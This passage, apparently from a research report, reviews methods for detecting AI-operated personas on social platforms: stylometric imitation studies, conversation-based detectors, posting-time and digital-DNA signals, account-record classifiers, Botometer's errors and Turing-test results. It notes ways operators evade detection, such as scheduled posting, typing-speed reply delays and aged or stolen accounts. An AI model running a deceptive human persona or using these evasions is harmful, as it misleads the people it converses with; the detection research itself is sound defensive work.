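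A steady style also doesn't prove that a human wrote the posts. In the table, the model's imitations of one blogger were more uniform than the blogger's own posts, although some of that similarity probably came from shared topics. If an operator prompts the model with the same character description for every post, Ruth's style might hardly change between March and May, whereas a real driver's style varies with mood, subject and time to write.

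### Imitating a particular person

An account takeover would be hard to notice if a model could copy the owner's everyday style from a few samples. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could copy the styles of 400 ordinary authors. They gave each model five texts by an author and a summary of what to write. The later studies used similar methods.

| Study | Models | Material | Result |
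|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | Five samples from each of 400 authors | Accepted as the same author: news 95–97%, email 96–97%, Reddit 50–66%, blogs 17–21% |
| Zeng and Nini | GPT-4o | Emails, text messages and tweets | Verification methods mostly rejected the imitations |
| Sawant | Qwen 3, with a smaller test of GLM-4 | Samples or style profiles of 50 bloggers | Less similar to the target than two random bloggers are to each other |
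| Gupta and Ishihara | Six, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Three reviews, about 2,100 words in all, from each of 100 reviewers | Accepted as the same author: Gemini 32.5%, the others 0–2.5% |

The high acceptance rates for news and email are misleading. When Wang and colleagues gave models the summary but no samples of the author's writing, the verifier still accepted 93 to 94 percent of the news articles and 85 to 86 percent of the emails. Each imitation covered the same content as the real text it was compared with, which probably accounts for much of the match. Samples made a clearer difference for blogs, where acceptance rose from 8–10 percent to 17–21 percent, but giving the models ten samples instead of two had little effect.

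Zeng and Nini found that even imitated emails, the most convincing of the three types of text they tested, usually failed authorship verification. More elaborate instructions did not consistently improve the imitations. Some detectors rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. This seems to be partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating.

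Gemini 3 Pro's higher score came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara counted about 700 sentences in its reviews that exactly matched sentences in the samples under one set of instructions, and about as many under another set that explicitly prohibited copying. They found only 58 such matches in total when they compared each real reviewer's texts with one another. The other models mostly reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. People have favourite expressions, so an imitation that never repeats any of them may be suspicious over a long history.

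The study used the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers. Consistent reviewers were generally easier to imitate, so imitations of ordinary people would probably succeed less often. However, all four studies gave models instructions and samples rather than training them on the author. Training can achieve more, as it did for Merrill and Srivastava's simulated officials and for the adapted texts of Rivera Soto and colleagues. None of the four tested the newest models of late 2026 as imitators.

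Ruth is an invented driver with no earlier writing for comparison, so her operator only has to make her posts look human and reasonably consistent. Copying someone's style matters when an operator takes over a real account or writes in a real person's voice, as one exposed operation did with an activist's.

### How one speaker's turns predict the other's

An account's replies may contain evidence that its standalone posts do not. People in conversation affect each other's mood, topics and way of speaking. *ChatbotID*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Yi, Wang and colleagues, proposes that a chatbot responds to a person's mood but has less effect on the person's mood in return.

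They measure this with a Granger causality test, which economists developed to find out whether one series of numbers helps predict another. Suppose that Ruth argues with a neighbour about bus lanes, and a model scores how positive or negative every message is. Let Y be the neighbour's scores and X be Ruth's. The test first predicts each of the neighbour's scores from the neighbour's own previous p scores:

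Y(t) = α₀ + α₁Y(t−1) + … + αₚY(t−p) + error.

It then adds Ruth's previous scores:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁Y(t−1) + … + βₚY(t−p) + γ₁X(t−1) + … + γₚX(t−p) + error.

If Ruth's messages have no predictive value, all the γ terms are zero. The test compares the sums of squared prediction errors, S₁ for the first equation and S₂ for the second:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/p] / [S₂/(n − 2p − 1)],

where n is the number of predicted messages. A large F gives a small p-value, meaning that so much improvement would be unlikely by chance. The investigator then swaps X and Y to test the other direction. Despite the name, the test measures prediction and does not prove that one person's mood caused the other's.

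In 200 everyday dialogues, the average p-values between two people were 0.04 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Between a person and a chatbot, they were 0.03 from person to chatbot and 0.45 from chatbot to person. ChatbotID trains a language model to classify dialogues while predicting which of these tests are significant and whether the dialogue contains flaws such as contradictions or failures of common sense.

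The researchers took human dialogues from four public collections, two of casual chat and two of tasks such as booking a hotel. To make the chatbot versions, they kept one speaker's lines and had a model such as GPT-4 rewrite the other's. ChatbotID's accuracy was 82 to 87 percent across the collections. The best competing detector in each was between 0.2 and 6 percentage points behind. Accuracy depended strongly on length:

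| Turns | DailyDialog (everyday chat) | PersonaChat (chat with assigned characters) | MultiWOZ (bookings and enquiries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| 6–10 | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 10–15 | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Over 15 | 87% | 87% | 89% |

The formula partly explains this. The test needs at least 17 messages from each speaker to look back five messages, the longest interval Yi and colleagues used, because with fewer the term n − 2p − 1 is zero or negative. To look back one message, it needs at least five from each speaker.

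However, the human lines in the chatbot dialogues were replies to the original human partner, written before the chatbot's lines existed, so the chatbot couldn't have influenced them. When there is no influence, p-values average about 0.5, close to the 0.45 in the study. The one-way pattern may come from how the researchers built the dialogues, and a real chatbot could affect a person's mood quite strongly.

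Yi and colleagues argue against this explanation with a test on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. ChatbotID was 79 percent accurate, but WildChat has no conversations between two people, so a detector that labelled every dialogue "chatbot" would score 100 percent. The next-best detector, which doesn't use Granger tests, scored 78 percent. It is still unclear whether ChatbotID's method works on real conversations. The method also covers only two speakers, and a thread with six participants would have 30 directions of influence to test.

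### Detection during a live conversation

Zhou and Rui's *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting* (EACL 2026) presents a detector that gives a verdict after every exchange. The detector combines each message and its reply with a summary of the earlier exchanges, then passes an updated summary to the next step. Training randomly drops some of the first speaker's messages so that the detector relies on the replies, whose author it has to identify. This raised accuracy from 93 to 98 percent.

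The detector was trained mainly on over 30,000 dialogues between people and over 90,000 between two copies of a model. About 2,000 more, between people and models, were used mostly for testing. The detector's accuracy was 98.1 percent for GPT-4o and 96 to 97 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, two models absent from training. SeqXGPT, the strongest competing method that also classified individual messages, matched it on GPT-4o but scored only 91 to 92 percent on the other two. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, scored between 52 and 81 percent on individual replies.

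Versions of the detector trained for a particular conversation length were 88 percent accurate after one exchange, 94 percent after two, 96 percent after three and 98 percent after four. Accuracy then stayed at about 98 percent up to ten exchanges. This plateau suggests that the detector recognises how a model replies, which is visible almost immediately, and gains little from inconsistencies that develop later.

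The human dialogues came from artificial settings. One collection had paid workers play assigned characters in messages of at most 15 words, and another used dialogues from English listening exams. The detector may have partly learned to recognise those collections. When Zhou and Rui tested it on longer answers to questions, a kind of text it had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to between 78 and 93 percent. Even if it were right about 98 percent of both people and personas, only a third of its flags would be correct on a platform where 1 percent of accounts are AI-operated.

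### Short posts, rewriting and honest use of AI

Combining posts helps with short texts only if the same writer produced them all. If Ruth's operator writes the quick replies and a model writes the longer posts, a combined sample would mix the two styles. An investigator could compare the replies and the longer posts separately, but would then have less text for each comparison.

Paraphrasing a text with another model removes some of its author's habits, but not necessarily all of them. Desai and colleagues found that what a person writes about can still identify them after a model has reworded the text. Models may also be able to recover a disguised style. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025), repeated attempts to mimic an author gradually restored parts of a style that another model had hidden.

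Translation software has a similar effect, and many honest people depend on it. Someone who writes in Polish and posts the English translation may have consistent habits that the translation removes. Desai and colleagues excluded non-English texts and machine-translated web pages when they measured false positives, so their very low rate doesn't apply to these users.

People who polish their own writing with AI are probably the largest source of false alarms. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the wording as AI-written in 81 percent of the texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. These labels count as correct in the study, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2 percent of the words, but they would be false alarms in a search for false personas. Suppose a fifth of the 990,000 people on the platform in the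 earlier example edit their posts this way, and a detector flags 80 percent of them. It would wrongly flag about 158,000 people to find at most 10,000 personas.

Judging ideas separately from wording could reduce this number. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99 percent of the same mixed texts, and to AI in 89 percent of texts written entirely by AI. A platform that acted only when both the ideas and the wording seemed to come from a model would avoid acting against most people who use AI to polish their posts. It would also miss personas whose operators decide what to say and use the model only to write it.

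In 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, which penalised people with a smaller English vocabulary.

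Newer detectors have much lower error rates overall, but the rate of one error in 9,687 texts is for all writers of English, not non-native writers specifically. If non-native writers wrote one in twenty of those texts and the single error was on one of theirs, their error rate would be about 0.2 percent, far below 61 percent. If they wrote hardly any of the texts, the result would be almost no evidence of how often the detector errs on their writing. A forum with many members who write in a second language would need to measure that rate on its own members' posts before acting on a detector's flags.

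## Timing and account records in datasets of real accounts

Posting times and account records, such as an account's age and number of followers, don't depend on how well the account's owner writes English. Researchers also have far more of this data than of long conversations with personas, and some datasets cover hundreds of thousands of real accounts. However, most of the bots in these datasets are older than today's language models, and the way researchers chose and labelled the accounts makes many detectors look better than they are.

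### Daily rhythm and gaps between posts

Most people sleep at roughly regular hours, so a chart of someone's posting times usually has a long quiet period each night, which hints at their time zone. According to her profile, Ruth is a driver whose shift starts at five, so she should also post very little on weekday mornings.

Suppose the shift ends at 1 p.m. and a real driver writes 5 percent of her weekday posts during it, on breaks. A simple scheduler that spreads posts evenly between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. would put 37.5 percent of them in the shift. With these invented rates, each weekday post from an AI-operated account adds 0.49 nats of evidence on average, so about 14 posts would provide the 6.8 nats that took 420 checked facts earlier. But this assumes that the posts are independent. If Ruth is a real driver who moved to late shifts for a month, all her morning posts that month share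 an innocent cause. An operator can also remove the mismatch by setting the scheduler to post when a driver would.

The gaps between posts can also help distinguish people from software. People tend to post in bursts, with several messages in a few minutes and then nothing for hours or days, so the distribution of their gaps has a long tail. Software that runs at fixed intervals, like the agent Paul with its heartbeats, is more likely to produce gaps near multiples of that interval.

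Pozzana and Ferrara (2018), in *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, examined the gaps between tweets in a collection of 16 million from the two weeks before the final round of France's 2017 presidential election. The gaps had a long-tailed distribution both for the accounts they classed as bots and for those they classed as human. Both groups also had peaks at round intervals such as 15 and 30 minutes, but the bots' peaks were much higher. Some bots were already drawing their gaps from long-tailed distributions to avoid detection, so the general shape of the distribution was a weak signal.

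### Changes within a session

Pozzana and Ferrara mainly studied how behaviour changes within a session, which they defined as a series of tweets without a break of an hour or more. They compared about 13,000 human sessions with 1,500 bot sessions, all 20 to 25 tweets long. As a session went on, people retweeted and replied more, mentioned more accounts and wrote shorter tweets. The bots' averages showed no clear trend.

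One possible explanation is that people get tired and choose actions that take less effort than writing an original post. Another is that they see more of other people's posts as the session continues, which gives them more to respond to.

The labels came from Botometer, which scores accounts on more than a thousand features. Pozzana and Ferrara treated the top 5 percent of scores as bots and scores below 0.4 as people, and left out the accounts in between. Botometer doesn't use sessions, so the labels did not directly create the pattern, but it does use other timing features. It also often mistakes people for bots, so the "bots" probably included some people with unusual habits.

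They also trained classifiers on a separate, manually labelled collection. With session information, the average AUC on held-out tweets was between 0.81 and 0.86. The study's more impressive comparison, 0.97 with session information and 0.83 without it, comes from testing the best classifiers on the whole collection, including the training tweets. Some of that 0.14 gain may therefore be memorisation.

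An AI-operated persona may not behave as uniformly within a session as a 2017 bot. A language model doesn't get tired, but an agent that reads a thread before each reply has more and more to respond to, like a person. Persona drift could also change its writing during a long session. A detector that treats any change within a session as a sign of a person could easily mistake such an account for a human one.

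### Digital DNA

Another way to study behaviour over time is to record only the order of an account's actions. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) introduced this method under the name "digital DNA". For Twitter accounts, A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, so an account that tweets, replies twice and then retweets is recorded as ACCT. Researchers could collect up to 3,200 tweets per account, so each string had at most that many letters.

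Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Social Fingerprinting*, compared these strings by their longest common substring, the longest unbroken series of actions they share. ACCTA and TCCTT, for example, share CCT. For every number k, the software finds the longest series that at least k accounts share. The length of this series falls quickly as k increases among unrelated people, but among bots with the same task it stays high until k nears the size of the group and then drops sharply. The software divides the accounts at the steepest drop and flags those with long shared series.

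The researchers tested the method on two groups of bots. The first had 991 accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014 by retweeting each of the candidate's posts within minutes, and the second had 464 accounts that advertised products on Amazon. The Rome bots had detailed profiles and thousands of followers, and mostly tweeted popular quotations. Each group was mixed with a similar number of human accounts. The method caught 963 of the Rome bots and wrongly flagged 18 of 942 human accounts. It caught 398 of the Amazon bots and wrongly flagged no human accounts. An older classifier that judged accounts one at a time caught 169 of the Rome bots.

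People can also share long series by chance. For two unrelated accounts with n actions each, a standard result on random strings puts the longest shared series at about

2 ln(n) / ln(1/p),

where p is the probability that two randomly chosen actions, one from each account, are of the same type. With 3,200 actions and all three types equally common, that is about 15 actions. If both people retweet 90 percent of the time and split the rest equally between tweets and replies, it is about 79. Enthusiastic supporters of a football club or a politician, who mostly retweet, could therefore look much more alike than other users do.

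Digital DNA in this form finds groups of accounts doing the same job, so it would not help with a single persona such as Ruth. A later version measures how much a compression program can shrink one account's string, since repetitive strings shrink more. When Wang and colleagues compared TRACE-Bot with older methods, this version was 82 percent accurate on a collection of real bots that used language models and 53 percent accurate on a simulated collection, where guessing would score 50 percent.

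### Agents with a schedule and reply delays

These timing studies are mainly of historical interest, because an operator can remove most of the obvious timing signals by giving an agent waking hours, irregular gaps in activity and a delay before each reply. The remaining signal is whether an account's timing is consistent with everything else about it.

One example is a reply posted sooner than a person could have typed it. At 40 words a minute, a 200-word reply takes five minutes to type. If an account often posts replies of that length 20 seconds after the message it is answering, nobody is typing them in the ordinary way. The owner could still be a person who pastes in prepared text or posts an AI assistant's drafts. An operator can remove this signal by delaying each reply for at least as long as a person would need to type it.

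A posting schedule may also fail to reflect events in the persona's life. If Ruth says she is in hospital for a week, her posting hours would normally change. British clocks went forward on 29 March 2026, so an agent on a schedule fixed in universal time would then have started and finished its day an hour later by local time. A person who schedules posts through an app could produce the same shift. A more careful operator would connect the schedule to the persona's notes, but the memory store would then have to keep timing consistent with the persona's other facts.

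Human supervision can also leave traces, such as pauses on the public holidays of the operator's country rather than the persona's. None of the timing studies here measured how often AI-operated accounts or real people show such mismatches, so investigators have no measured likelihood ratios for them.

### Account age and followers

Other detectors use records that build up slowly and that a language model cannot rewrite. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested this approach on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 1,387 labeled human and 1,045 labeled bot. The account records had 24 features, including the account's age, how many accounts followed it and how many it followed, its average posts per day, how complete its profile was, and how many digits its username contained. Katyal compared these with 12 features of the account's writing, such as the length of its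 self-description and the number of links in a single tweet.

The main classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is more than three years old.

| Features | AUC | People wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0.830 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Account records only | 0.977 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
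| Both | 0.981 | 2.2% | 10.2% |

The AUCs are averages over five divisions of the data, while the error rates come from one test set of 730 accounts.

Katyal then simulated an operator who uses a language model to clean up the bots' tweets. A program reduced the links, hashtags and mentions to typical human levels and removed long stretches of capital letters. This lowered the writing model's AUC on the test set from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the writing measurements with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. The account-record model stayed at 0.981 in both tests because rewriting tweets changes none of its inputs.

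The comparison also puts writing at a disadvantage, because the writing model mostly counts things like words and hashtags in a short self-description and one tweet. The stylometric methods described earlier use hundreds of words and improve as posts accumulate. The simpler model's AUC of 0.830 is a poor guide to how well they would do on the same accounts.

A bigger problem is that many of the accounts labelled as human evidently belonged to celebrities or organisations. The human accounts had gained an average of 741 followers a day since they were created, and 46 percent had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1 percent of the bots. A rule that flagged every account without a badge would catch 99 percent of the bots in this collection, but it would also flag 54 percent of the human accounts, and on a local forum it would flag nearly everybody. The badge has meant less since late 2022,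 when Twitter began selling it.

Account age has a similar weakness. It was the most important feature in the combined model, and the human accounts were about 2,420 days old on average, compared with about 1,430 for the bots. Ruth's forum account dates only from March, but real newcomers also have new accounts. If 1 percent of accounts were bots, only about one flag in five would be correct, even at the error rates in the table.

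Katyal also acknowledges that the data date from 2017 and 2018, that people assigned the labels by looking at profiles, and that the rewriting test did not use a language model. Operators can also defeat these features by building up accounts patiently, buying old ones or using stolen ones. For such cases, Katyal suggests looking for a break in an account's history, such as six quiet years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. Such a break would be incoherence over time, whereas the 24 features mostly measure whether an account is new and poorly connected, which can be true of a consistent person.

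### TRACE-Bot

TRACE-Bot, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, combines account records with behaviour and text, and they tested it on bots that use language models. It has three kinds of input:

- Profile data include the username, self-description, creation date, follower counts and privacy settings.
- Behaviour data come from a string of original tweets, retweets and replies, much like digital DNA. The software compresses the string and records how much it shrinks.
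- Tweet data are scores from two AI-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR. For each account, the software calculates their average, spread and extremes, and the share of tweets that score above a threshold.

GPT-2 converts the written parts of the profile into a list of numbers, and a small neural network processes the numerical data. A second small network combines the results and classifies the account.

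Researchers tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. Fox8-23 has 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 real bot accounts that posted text from language models. BotSim-24 comes from a simulated social network and has 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots. TRACE-Bot was 98.5 percent accurate on Fox8-23 and 97.5 percent accurate on BotSim-24. The published precision and recall (the true positive rate) imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 human accounts in the Fox8-23 test (1.8 percent) and 9 of the 200 in the BotSim-24 test (4.5 percent).

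Wang and colleagues also ran the detector with some of its inputs removed:

| Inputs | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweet scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The TRACE-Bot paper attributes the method's success to the combination, but the profile alone did just as well on the real bots and better on the simulated ones. The order of an account's actions was almost useless on BotSim-24. These results therefore only weakly support the idea that a persona can be detected by its behaviour over time.

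The profiles may have been easy to separate for reasons unrelated to AI. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from four older research collections, mostly from 2017 to 2019, so they must have existed by then. TRACE-Bot takes creation date as an input, so it could use that date to separate out any bot accounts created later. In the simulated collection, the bots' profiles probably reflect choices by the people who built the simulation. Neither problem proves that TRACE-Bot relied on these differences, but a test on human and bot accounts of the same age, interests and period would be much more convincing.

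The false alarm rate also depended on the ratio of bots to people in training. When the training data for Fox8-23 contained three bots for every person, precision fell to 83 percent. The figures work out to 47 of 228 people wrongly flagged, or 21 percent, compared with 1.8 percent after balanced training. A platform would have to train and adjust the detector for its own share of bots, which it doesn't know.

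### Why benchmark scores can mislead

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of problem is common. They trained very small decision trees, with at most four questions in a row, on each of 11 widely used collections of Twitter accounts. On most of the collections, these trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

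In one popular dataset, a rule that checked only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" classified 98 percent of accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned an earthquake and asked them for details. The people who answered became the human sample.

The same 3,474 people were the human group in the main digital DNA experiments and in Pozzana and Ferrara's classifier. Digital DNA does not use the words in a tweet, so it could not rely on the earthquake shortcut. But everyone in the sample had replied to a stranger at least once, and replies are one of the three actions the method records. People who never reply to anyone might be harder for it to identify as human.

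In another collection, a check for the verified badge was 82 percent accurate, five points below the best detector. Verified accounts in that collection were automatically labelled as human, while other accounts needed agreement between several annotators. Annotators also make mistakes. Hays and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to call an account a bot if they disagreed with its opinions.

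If bots were that easy to recognise, a detector trained on some collections should also work on others. To test this, the researchers trained a random forest on all but one of the collections and ran it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots correctly identified and the share of people correctly identified. Guessing gives 50 percent.

| Collection left out | Tested on familiar collections | Tested on the one left out |
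|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-2020 | 78% | 55% |
| Stock-2018 | 75% | 56% |
| Gilani-2017 | 78% | 52% |
| Caverlee-2011 | 71% | 57% |
| Midterm-2018 | 77% | 77% |
| Cresci-2017 | 75% | 84% |

On the first four collections, the detector did only slightly better than chance. The last two share accounts or collection methods with others in the training data, which probably explains why the detector did better on them.

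These classifiers used counts of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships, much the same records as Katyal used. An AUC of 0.977 on one collection is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another. Katyal tried the account-record model on a public sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, and some of the highest-scoring accounts had names followed by long strings of digits. But the sample had no labels, so the test could not measure accuracy. Hays and colleagues did not examine Fox8-23, but they criticised three of the four collections its human accounts came from.

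### Botometer and its critics

For years, Botometer was the most widely used bot detector in social science. It gave each Twitter account a score, and researchers typically counted every account above a chosen threshold as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested this approach by collecting daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The sample included American and German politicians, bots that were mostly self-declared, and a set of accounts labelled by Botometer's developers.

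Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots with an AUC of 0.93, but for the German politicians the AUC was only 0.77, even though a person could easily tell a member of the Bundestag from a program that posts generated art. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then adjusted the sample so that 15 percent of accounts were bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter, and used a strict threshold from a published study. Forty-one percent of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots. With only the German politicians as the human group, 76 percent of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

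The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 percent of the newly collected bots and 7 percent of the German politicians were above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. Two researchers who checked the same politician in different weeks could have disagreed about whether the account was a bot.

Gallwitz and Kreil, who had found no social bots among hundreds of flagged accounts, also tested Botometer on well-known people. In April 2018 it classed 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual threshold. By May 2019 the figure had dropped to 0.4 percent, possibly because its developers had added those accounts to its training data as examples of humans. If so, memorised accounts may partly explain the other study's good result for American politicians, which used scores from the same spring. Botometer did worse on other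 groups in 2019, flagging 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and classing 61 percent of the bots in one public directory as human.

Gallwitz and Kreil also object to using such scores to estimate how common bots are. Any choice of threshold depends on an assumption about the share of bots, which is what the researchers want to measure. A study of the 2017 German election had reported that 9.9 percent of political parties' followers were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8 percent. A change in the tool is a far more likely explanation than a real increase of that size in 20 months.

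Botometer's developers replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that some of the German politicians might really have used automation. The two researchers then inspected the accounts of all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold. They found one who had linked her Facebook account so that her posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, so inactivity was apparently enough to make a person look like a bot.

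The developers also released a fourth version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that it performed better overall and dealt with some of their criticism, but they thought its weaknesses in other languages and its changing scores could still cause problems. The developers' own guidance had already warned against treating every account above some score as a bot. Many of the errors in published studies came from researchers who did so anyway and never looked at the accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that researchers inspect flagged accounts by hand before making claims about the number of bots. In a search for deceptive personas, this would at least remove obvious false alarms, such as a Nobel laureate's account being flagged.

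### What outsiders can see and what platforms keep

In 2023 Twitter ended the free data access that most of this research had depended on. Katyal's study therefore could not make a direct comparison with Botometer, which worked on live Twitter data that nobody can now reconstruct for accounts collected in 2017. The complete TwiBot-20 collection requires an application, which Katyal could not complete in time. Katyal also knew of no public, manually labeled collection of accounts confirmed to be run by language models. Fox8-23 comes close, but its bots are from 2023 and its human accounts are older.

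Outsiders can still read public posts one account at a time, and on many sites they can see posting times, joining dates and follower counts. This is enough to follow a few suspicious accounts for months, but a reliable human baseline is hard to establish this way because it requires complete histories from thousands of ordinary users. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request some non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks.

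Platforms have much better evidence about who or what is using an account:

| Question | What outsiders can often see | What the platform may also hold |
|---|---|---|
| When is the account active? | Times of public posts | Logins, reading activity and deleted posts |
| Who controls it? | Profile, username and joining date | Email address, phone number, devices and network addresses |
| Has it changed hands? | Sudden changes in topic, style or hours | Changes of password, device and location |
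| Does software operate it? | Regular gaps and very fast replies | Clicks, typing and the app behind each post |

Which records belong in each column can change. When Gallwitz and Kreil inspected suspected bots, Twitter's public data still included the name of the app that had sent each tweet, which helped them recognise automatic posting.

Private data can also mislead, because families share computers, privacy software hides a user's location, and people with disabilities may control a website through assistive software. Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are a newer difficulty because they click and type for real customers.

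Outsiders have no way to check how well platforms use these signals. Twitter said bots made up less than 5 percent of the users it counted for advertising, and Musk, while negotiating to buy the company, said the share was much higher. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have reasons to misstate the number of bots.

The administrator of a small forum can see more than an outside researcher, because forum software commonly records logins and network addresses. On the Hull forum, the administrator could check whether Ruth's account was active during her shift even on mornings when it posted nothing. A phone that stays logged in all day could produce some of that activity without her touching it, so the administrator would need to know what the software counts as a visit.

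## Whether people notice over time

Most members of the Hull forum only read Ruth's posts and perhaps chat with her now and then. They cannot see login records and will never run a stylometric test. Researchers have often tested whether people can tell a model from a person, but usually in conversations of a few minutes. In the few longer tests, people had far more evidence but did not become much more suspicious.

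### Five-minute conversations

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers. Judges messaged the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages. Some models had instructions to adopt the persona of a shy 19-year-old interested in internet culture.

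| System | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real people it competed with more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing. Shared local knowledge may have helped judges a little. Llama with the persona won 65 percent of its games among the online workers but only 45 percent among the students, who could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Members of a Hull forum have a similar advantage when judging an invented bus driver. Even so, the students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69 percent of the time.

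Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. They most often based their verdicts on language style (27 percent) or the flow of the conversation (23 percent), and some had only a gut feeling. One judge who mistook GPT-4.5 for the person wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few tried either. Their verdicts were most often right when they based them on how a partner handled questions or on something the partner didn't know. Contradictions could hardly matter, since people reveal very little about their lives in eight messages.

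Most people on a forum read conversations without joining in. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this situation in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* by giving 109 students transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The students were right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for the people who had asked the questions. The students judged the best GPT-4 persona to be human in 78 percent of cases and real people to be human in 58 percent. The two groups came from different populations, which may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but the students also couldn't ask follow-up questions or see how long replies took.

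Readers mostly cited "unnatural responses" when they chose AI, and plausible answers or an informal tone when they chose human. Many first looked for formal language and good grammar as signs of AI, then began to distrust excessive slang too. Their accuracy improved with practice, although nobody told them which judgments were right.

The readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest this was because the original questioners ended a conversation early once they were sure, so the short transcripts contained more obvious clues.

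### A few more minutes

The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describe an online game with the same problem. Players' accuracy rose to about 80 percent after two to three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages, and then stopped improving, although some games lasted 25 minutes. Players who were still unsure may have kept talking, so the longest games could have been the hardest.

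*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared a two-minute chat with a five-minute test. When the model was instructed to act human, judges were right 44 percent of the time in the short version and 71 percent in the long one. But judges in the long version could also compare a person and an AI side by side, and they earned a bonus for a correct answer. In the short version every partner was an AI, so a judge who called everyone an AI would have scored 100 percent. The model was also very small, with one billion parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of three extra minutes.

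Rahimov and colleagues also summarise a test without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 percent of the time. That result is consistent with time helping, but GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the tests differed in other ways. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that length alone made no significant difference in spoken dialogues.

### A hundred generated turns

Keeping volunteers talking for hours is expensive, so Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, had each model generate most of the conversation. They gave it 100 turns of a real person's chat history to imitate. The model then wrote both sides of ten more conversations of ten turns each, which the software added to the history. Finally, the model exchanged ten turns with a volunteer.

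The 236 judges saw those last ten turns next to a conversation between the same volunteer and the person the model was imitating. The pass rate is the share of verdicts in which a judge mistook the model's conversation for the human one. For comparison, the researchers ran tests of 3 and 10 turns without the generated part.

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
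| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

(The 44.6 percent is lower than both of the results it averages, 48.2 and 45.3, so it is probably a slip for about 46.5.)

The drop between 3 and 10 turns suggests that judges do better with more to read. The drop between 10 and 110 turns happened because the model's imitation got worse. Judges saw only ten turns in both cases, so they could not have noticed a contradiction between turn 5 and turn 105. When each side could send only one message at a time, Claude's messages went from an average of 2 words longer than the real person's to 17 words longer, and its pass rate fell from 52 percent to zero. Judges also disliked emojis that only repeated the text.

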